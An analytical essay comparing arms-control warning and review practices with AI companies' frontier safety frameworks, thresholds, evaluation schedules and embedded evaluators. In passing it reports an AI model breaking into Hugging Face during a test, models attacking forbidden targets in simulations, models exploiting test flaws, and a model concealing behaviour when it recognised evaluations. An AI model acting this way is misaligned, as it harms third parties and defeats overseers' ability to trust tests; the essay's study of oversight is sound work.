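Even a precise warning is hard to refute when the danger is rare. If an epidemic has a constant annual risk r, the chance of n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97 per cent at the experts' baseline risk of 0.3 per cent, and 86 per cent at the higher figure of 1.5 per cent. A decade without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which estimate is right, even though one is five times the other.

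Warnings that people act on are hard to score for accuracy in health care too. Simpson and colleagues point out that health warning systems exist partly to control the spread of new technologies, so a warning may reduce the impact it predicted. If hospitals hold back from buying a device because of a warning, the device has little impact and the warning looks mistaken. Under a weapons treaty, if no weapon is seen after a warning, a government may also have developed it in secret, or the warning may have been early.

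For this reason some researchers prefer to judge forecasts by their use. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. Sutherland (2009), reporting on the first conservation scan, likewise wrote that the aim was to find issues early enough to respond, not to predict the future. This approach is sensible, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the warning. A health service could approximate this by comparing hospitals that acted on a warning with hospitals that didn't, but a single global treaty has no comparison group.

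None of the forecasters whose accuracy was measured worked under a treaty body's conditions. Most wrote about open technology, while the most important facts in a treaty review may be secret. Survey organisers took the median of individual answers, whereas treaty delegates negotiate the wording. A median keeps a worried minority from deciding the result, but it also prevents one participant from deleting a concern that everyone else shares. Any of the three governments could have done that with the joint paper of 1980.

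A treaty body could still collect the data needed to score its own work. It would have to record each warning with a date and a probability, and list the developments it considered and dismissed, so later readers could count misses as well as false alarms. Part of this is already happening outside the treaties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's winter 2025–26 *AIxBio Horizon Scan* gives experts' predictions of what AI will be able to do in biology over the next three years, which anyone can check when the time is up. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to doing more, since the annual conservation scan has a budget of £9,000 and often spends less.

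## Capability thresholds in AI frameworks compared with the treaty record

An AI company can set and change thresholds for its own models without anyone else's approval. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August because the company's models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest levels.

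### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law lets the companies set the thresholds. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

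Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. They must also allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others.

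Companies respond to these rules partly in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" for this purpose in May, and Anthropic keeps statutory definitions of catastrophic risk out of its main policy. The thresholds people usually quote may therefore not be the ones a regulator enforces.

### Ability, user, baseline, test and consequence

Besides its threshold for helping people with basic training, Anthropic has one for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it revised in May 2026. It covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" without which such weapons are now very hard to develop. The threshold assumes that the user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. The AI must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom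 the team would otherwise have to recruit. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm has to be comparable to Covid-19 or worse. For models that meet this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection.

This threshold is unusually precise about the user and the baseline, but it includes no test. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It dropped prespecified tests in October 2024, saying they might miss new risks or be triggered too early. Since then it has relied on a written argument about each model.

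OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, applies when a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares this assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI sets in advance the automated evaluation scores that indicate a model may have reached the threshold. Experts can follow up with slower studies, including laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

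The upper threshold, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI puts biological tests first because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. This seems to overlook systems that are dangerous only in chemistry. The drug-discovery software that proposed thousands of toxic molecules in 2022 was good at one chemical task, and nobody would have expected it to do well on a biology test.

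Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Its domain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats covers models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of such a threat. Since April the domain has also had a lower level, for risks that are significant but less than severe. Early warning tests have alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches the critical level. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before its general release. For misuse, Google DeepMind does not require these deployment safeguards while a model is used only inside the company.

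The fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023 are a good idea because, if evaluators compared each model only with the previous one, a dangerous ability could build up in steps that each looked harmless. But when they decide which safeguards are enough, all three companies allow comparison with a baseline that changes over time. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker protection, but OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

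### When developers could not rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use other software on its own, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted on less evidence than the OPCW's board had wanted before it would comment on Novichoks.

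The largest case so far concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

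OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to reach that level. Confirming this rating took 25 days. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed that summer. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

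No treaty body has gone from a first suspicion to a formal finding so quickly. But OpenAI had not updated its framework when Astra reached Critical, although it wrote in April 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached that level. The rule in force was therefore to halt development until the company had specified safeguards for Critical, and the framework contained none.

OpenAI slowed work on Astra but did not stop all of it. Earlier that summer, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating. In the same announcement,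 it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI can reply that it had specified the safeguards by then, which is all its rule requires. The safeguards were also substantial. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Filters and monitoring provided further protection. But OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result within a few weeks, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard was demanding or was written to suit the model.

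Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been harder to apply. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but found its own assessment uncomfortably subjective. Anthropic says it therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so as not to rely on that assessment alone.

Anthropic then revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July text, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. The argument is fair, and Anthropic published it. But the July text also rules out a broader reading under which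 a model would cross the threshold sooner. Anthropic made this change when it was already finding it hard to show that its models were below the threshold.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them requires moving to newer standards based on different mathematics. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. US agencies had issued differing warnings three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the National Security Agency calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement,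 three federal bodies, including the agency, reported no immediate and widespread threat.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework had named the ability to break widely used cryptographic systems mathematically. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devising new kinds of attack on them. A mathematical break might count as a new kind of attack, but the tests that OpenAI described for Astra looked for flaws in software. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but its research threshold covers AI that dramatically accelerates top research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. Cryptography fits that description, but for now Anthropic evaluates only research on AI. Google DeepMind's description of its cyber domain covers help with cyberattacks in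 general and doesn't single out cryptography.

By the standards used for the treaty bodies, the companies succeeded at scanning in this case but failed to set a threshold. They were testing their models' cryptographic capabilities before release and reported their findings to the US government, but they had no agreed response ready because they had no threshold for those capabilities. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are still adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A threshold written in advance could have required those safeguards before the models reached that level of capability.

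Outsiders cannot calculate the response delay because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This secrecy is reasonable for the same reason that governments were reluctant to publish data on nerve agents. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but everyone else has to move as well, so the companies do not control most of the delay.

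### Applying the four tests

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the unforeseen? | Partly: one open-ended research threshold, tested only for AI research | Only within three tracked categories | Only within its named domains, though it looks for others |
| Can anyone check it? | Written arguments, published with redactions | Preset scores, then overall judgement | Early warning tests, then expert analysis |
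| Safety margin | No fixed figure since 2024 | No fixed figure, but work on safeguards starts early | An adjustable buffer below the critical level |
| Who can move it? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and one officer | The company | The company |

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power. The company removed it in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. The IAEA, by contrast, kept an exact figure for plutonium that its own spokesman called too high. Anthropic's choice is more honest, but it leaves outsiders with no number to compare a model against.

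Google DeepMind can widen or narrow its buffer. If progress is so fast that the buffer looks too small, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold if a model triggers an alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it would also let a company under commercial pressure change the threshold to avoid acting on an alert. It would help if Google DeepMind published each change along with the result that prompted it.

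### Adding a general clause to the list

AI frameworks consist almost entirely of lists, without the general ban that backs up the chemical treaty's Schedules. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this confines the framework to specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI's first version was broader because it included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies.

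The treaty's general purpose criterion depends on intent, but a developer rating a new model doesn't yet know who will use it or why. A similar clause in a company's framework would therefore have to depend on harm. OpenAI already defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A general clause could apply to any newly found ability that might plausibly cause harm on that scale, whether or not a category covers it.

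One objection to a clause about severe harm is that it gives evaluators nothing to measure. It would not specify which test a developer should run, just as the general ban does not specify which plant inspectors should visit. The clause could also have no practical effect, because the people who decide whether it applies want to release the model.

The clause would be more useful if it specified what happens after a surprise and left the search for surprises to the evaluators. It could require the company to restrict access at once, name the person who decides, and set a deadline for telling the government and an outside assessor. Anthropic and OpenAI did several of these things with the cryptography findings, though no threshold required it. Writing the steps down would take little effort and would bind a company less inclined to take them.

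### Acting when danger cannot be excluded

The Novichok case is the best argument for acting before proof, because the evidence the OPCW's board wanted came only after an attack. The IAEA takes a more cautious approach, defining a "significant quantity" as an amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". AI companies applied the same principle to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra.

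Astra was a hit, because further tests confirmed the suspicion. The two decisions of 2025 are harder to score. The small laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, so the precautions may have come early. But because of them, the companies had safeguards in place when stronger models arrived.

Critics can reasonably say that this principle will become less useful as models improve, because developers will be unable to rule out some danger in almost any of them. A threshold that every model crosses no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Dangerous abilities are also rare enough that most alarms may be false, as they were at Britain's early warning centre for health technologies. False alarms matter because the safeguards they prompt can be burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used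 by the work it monitors, and it warns customers that the checks on Astra will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

As with additions to the Schedules, the evidence required should depend on how burdensome the response is. For an AI company, tighter security and closer monitoring are easy to reverse, so being unable to rule out the danger should be enough to justify them. A long halt in development is far more burdensome, and it is reasonable to ask for better evidence first. OpenAI's August decisions roughly followed this pattern, although its framework makes no such distinction at the Critical level.

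### Keeping motives out of capability ratings

The reassuring 1980 paper on genetic engineering depended partly on a judgement about governments' motives. A simple formula shows how much such a judgement can hide. Suppose that N groups a year attempt an attack. Each succeeds with probability p₀ using the baseline tools and p₁ with the model's help, and a successful attack does harm H. If the model does not change the number of attempts:

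Added harm per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Developers can at least partly test p₁ − p₀, which reflects the model's ability to help, but they can't test N, the number of attempts a year, because it depends on motives. If p₀ were 1 per cent and p₁ were 3 per cent, to use invented figures, the model would add an average of one successful attack every five years at ten attempts a year, or one every fifty years at one attempt a year. Its capability rating should be the same in both cases, because the model is the same. If reviewers persuade themselves that N is close to zero, as the experts of 1980 did, almost any ability will look acceptable.

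The frameworks mostly keep capability separate from intent, with some exceptions. One argument OpenAI accepts for a safeguard is that people with access to the model will not misuse it. This is a judgement about motives, but it comes after the capability rating and doesn't lower it. At the same stage, Google DeepMind considers how often related events have happened. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold mixes capability and intent more, because it considers only teams realistic for real-world attackers. If the company underestimated who might try, it could rate a model too low.

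Unlike a chemical, an AI model may itself tend to behave well or badly. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's previous model, without its production safeguards, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI correctly rated Astra Critical anyway, because good behaviour in a test does not remove a model's ability to attack.

There is good reason to consider motives when choosing safeguards, but not to include them in the rating. A rating that ignores motives can exaggerate the danger, since plenty of people have the skill to do terrible things and never try, and safeguards against an attack that nobody wants to carry out are wasted. But if the rating includes motives, a reader can't see how much of the reassurance comes from tests and how much from a guess about people's motives. The model may also change N, since a task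 that looks easier may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

### Thresholds set in terms of risk

The formula also raises the question of why companies base their limits on ability when what matters is harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine limits based on risk instead in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for example by capping the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it forces a company to state how much risk it is willing to impose on other people. It would also take account of safeguards, and the same limit could apply to poisons, viruses and cyberattacks.

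Such a threshold depends on estimates that are poor. For example, nobody can yet check the experts' estimates of the chance of a major epidemic in 2028. A company that wanted to release a model could choose a low estimate of N to stay under the limit, and nobody could prove it wrong. Koessler and her co-authors accept this problem and recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

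That division of labour seems right, and the companies have done about half of it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm and Anthropic's comparison with Covid-19 indicate how bad an outcome has to be, but neither company states what probability of that outcome it would accept. If they published even a rough limit, readers could ask whether the capability thresholds were consistent with it. The IAEA's advisers did something similar in the 1970s, when they proposed a probability of detection alongside the quantity of plutonium.

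### Judging one's own product

In some respects, developers have a much easier job than treaty bodies. They can test the model itself, while the OPCW's board had to assess the Novichoks without samples or reliable data. They can also act without getting other countries to agree. OpenAI paused work on Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, while the Novichok listing took more than two years. However, testing an AI model can be dangerous in a way that weighing plutonium is not. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test.

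The drawback of this speed is that the companies judge their own products. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April update an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The teams making these internal judgements can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July, a few weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

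Interests probably distorted some treaty reviews too, but Sweden was able to publish its disagreement in 1980. A sceptical expert within a company may have no way to do the same.

Outside assessors can partly fill this gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations, including METR, would work inside the company. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic commits to choosing reviewers with no financial interest in the company and to letting them comment publicly on its redactions. These arrangements are more open than those of the IAEA's advisory group, whose reports even member states cannot read.

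The assessors can criticise a threshold but can't change it. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can propose a change to its Schedules, and the treaty sets a deadline for responding. At Anthropic, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy can propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An outside expert who thinks a threshold is too high can publish the argument, but the company has no deadline for answering it.

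## Evaluation schedules in AI frameworks compared with the treaty record

AI companies do much of their testing for dangerous abilities shortly before they release a model, their last chance to keep it from the public. But employees may have used the model for months by then, and its abilities can keep growing after release as people find better ways to use it. The rules in force therefore also set other triggers for testing.

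### What triggers a new evaluation

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only employees use them. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, can also trigger a new assessment. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release, and later versions if they have meaningful new abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) also began to require a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for automating AI research.

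Anthropic's Risk Reports are triggered mainly by elapsed time. They are due every three to six months, whether or not the company has released anything. Each report describes the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, so the information can be seven months old by the time the next report appears. The reports cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and they must review decisions made since the last report to start using such models.

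A rule that requires tests only when a model is released would currently have a gap. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. During such a pause, the rule would not require any tests, though employees can keep using stronger models. The cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced five days later came from unreleased models.

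Incidents have prompted new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

The European Union's Code of Practice combines several triggers for evaluation. Signatories must fully assess a model before they put it on the market, and send a report on it to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, or after new training or tools have changed what the model can do. If they make such a change deliberately, they must update the report before releasing the changed model. They must also update reports on their most capable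 models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they define themselves, based on time, computing power or stage of development. The six-month requirement applies only to models on the market, not to those a company keeps for internal use.

### The earlier fixed rules

The first frameworks relied on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A model trained twice as efficiently on the same chips has twice the effective compute.

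| Company | First rule for a new evaluation | Main trigger now |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Three to six months since the last report |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every rise of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | New releases and substantial advances |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | New releases and meaningful new abilities |

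These multiples can be converted to months using an example in Anthropic's current policy, in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, it doubles in just under four months, grows fourfold in seven and a half months and sixfold in nearly ten. The three-month clause would therefore usually have applied first for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind (2024) planned to give its early warning tests a buffer large enough to cover the gap between rounds of testing. It was right to base the buffer on the length of the gap, because a model has more time to improve during a longer gap.

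Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because it had found that the shorter interval would have made its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The policy in force in May 2025 kept the fourfold rule and measured six months of accumulated improvements in calendar time, because the company had no better way to measure them. The 2026 policy dropped the fourfold rule. One report can now cover many models, which suits a company that releases them often.

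OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer includes its earlier rule, preserved in the AGORA archive, of testing at every twofold increase in training compute. Google DeepMind has also dropped its sixfold rule. Training compute had probably become a worse guide to ability. From late 2024, developers made large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, and a rule based on training compute could miss much of that improvement. When OpenAI announced the 2025 framework, it also stressed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

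One advantage of the old rules was that an outsider with a rough estimate of a company's computing power could work out whether a test was due. The company now decides whether a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one.

### How much an ability can grow before anyone acts

If reviews are T months apart, assessment takes A and action takes D, the longest response delay is T + A + D. Suppose that a measured ability doubles every d months. By the time a measure takes effect, the ability may have grown by this factor:

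Growth = 2^((T + A + D)/d)

The safety margin must be at least as large. For example, an alarm set at half the dangerous level gives a twofold margin, which lasts for one doubling.

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has grown at a fairly steady rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has human experts complete more than a hundred software tasks, then estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can finish with a 50 per cent chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, in METR's fit as of October 2026, this length has doubled about every 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023.

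The table shows the growth for three testing intervals. Two months is a plausible time for a company to assess and act, since OpenAI took 25 days just to confirm Astra's rating. The three-year allowance for a treaty body is the one used earlier.

| Time between tests | Growth if action is immediate | If it takes two months | If it takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 420 times |
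| Six months | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 960 times |
| Sixty months | 18,000 times | 25,000 times | 6.6 million times |

A company that tests every six months and needs two more months to act should set its warning threshold at about a quarter of the dangerous level. METR's estimate of the doubling time has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, so the required ratio of the dangerous level to the threshold could be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.1.

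The bottom row assumes the trend lasts five years, though nobody knows whether it will. If it did, a model that can now do 16-hour tasks would handle tasks that take a person almost 150 years of full-time work. No company could set a warning threshold that far below the dangerous level, so a bigger margin can't make a five-year interval safe.

Testing monthly instead of every six months cuts the required margin by a factor of about 2.3, regardless of how long it takes to act. Shortening the assessment or the installation of safeguards by five months would have the same effect. A company that already tests monthly would gain more from preparing safeguards in advance than from testing weekly, because most of its remaining delay comes from assessment and installation.

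The formula also shows how long a given buffer would last. The sixfold buffer that Anthropic gave up in 2024 was measured in effective compute, but a sixfold buffer in task length would last about 11 months at METR's rate. That is long enough to test every six months and still have almost five months to act.

### Why task length is a rough stand-in for danger

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, so they are tidier than most real work. METR has found that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing similarly in other fields, but from very different starting levels. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better overall than novices without it, although task length was growing quickly at the time.

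Measurement is also getting harder. METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that range. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the test. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cheating.

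Danger may also increase suddenly. If making a weapon takes ten steps and a model can help with nine, an attacker may still fail, and a small improvement on the tenth could matter more than several doublings on the other nine. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. The table is good enough for comparing testing intervals, but I wouldn't use it to set a margin for biological weapons.

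### Testing more often can mean testing worse

By the formula alone, a company should test as often as it can, but frequent tests tend to be shallow. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, including time spent repairing broken tasks and checking for cheating. Its results page, last updated in May, lists three recent models it had not measured, including GPT-5.5.

The earlier formula for reviews that may miss a capability gives rough numbers for this trade-off. A thorough test every six months that detects a dangerous ability 90 per cent of the time gives an average wait of 3.7 months before detection. A quick monthly test gives a shorter average wait if it detects the ability more than 24 per cent of the time.

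The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of success, which is why it seems to favour quick tests. But twelve monthly runs of the same automated test are far from independent. If the test lacks the tool or prompt needed to bring out an ability, every run will miss that ability.

More frequent testing also produces more false alarms, which matters most if each alarm halts a release. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each run, independent of other runs, a company that runs it twice a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that year. A company that runs it monthly has a 46 per cent chance.

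Some tests have also stopped being informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines how Anthropic judged its models' ability to automate research in February 2026. Models were by then scoring near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so running those tests weekly would have added no information, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Better tools can bring out abilities a model already had. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that a weaker model with better surrounding software could outperform a stronger one. Testing the model alone would miss this effect. The EU Code requires an update when new tools undermine the case for a model's safety, but Anthropic's rule for extra analysis of public models depends on the release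 of a more capable model, so an old model with new tools might not get this analysis until the next regular report.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Callahan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, reports that Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute all found evidence that GPT-5.6 reasoned about its evaluations and concealed behaviour in them. Anthropic concedes in its August report that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, more tests will only add false reassurance. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, which unannounced inspections and remote cameras helped them address.

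More frequent testing is therefore better only while the tests stay informative. A sensible schedule would combine frequent, cheap automated tests with slower expert studies that change each round, and add an extra round after a surprise. The EU Code's mixture of light and full assessments comes close to this. Watching how a model behaves in ordinary use would help with the problem of recognition, but it requires someone to be present between tests.

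### Evaluators inside the companies

A continuous presence brings T close to zero for anything the evaluators can see. METR had already moved away from testing at release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March regardless of the companies' release schedules, but it still covered only that month.

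In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside a company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which no test of a model can show.

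Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all the evidence behind its safety decisions, because some would help malicious people or competitors. The company hopes that evaluators who have seen the evidence can give the public a reasoned judgement instead.

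OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with its four assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a form of training by trial and error) and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. That seems right, because a four-month project with an agreed scope is closer to a long inspection than to a permanent presence.

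### What the evaluators may publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies also discussed having staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would make it harder for them to judge several companies by one standard, as METR did in its pilot.

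Under the terms that followed, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. In the first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. That is an improvement on June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

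Apollo's terms at OpenAI have a similar effect. OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Trade secrets are a concern because facts about how a company trains its models can be valuable to rivals as well as important for judging risk. The chemical treaty's board has a partial solution, which is that any member state can ask for the fully referenced version of its report. AI companies could likewise give an unredacted version of their reports to a few officials bound by secrecy. Anthropic already promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so a few more readers would add little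 to the risk of a leak.

METR's staff are in a weaker position than the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares them. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas AI companies admit outsiders by choice. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators, although it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes making embedded evaluators part of American law, which could give them a right to stay.

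Even then, evaluators would shorten only the time to detection, not the time the company takes to respond.

### Slower reviews by international panels

Two international bodies review AI at intervals closer to the treaties' intervals. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, like the members of the OPCW's scientific advisory board. They must report once a year, informing policy without prescribing it, and their remit excludes military uses. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, the same month as the first UN-sponsored dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva.

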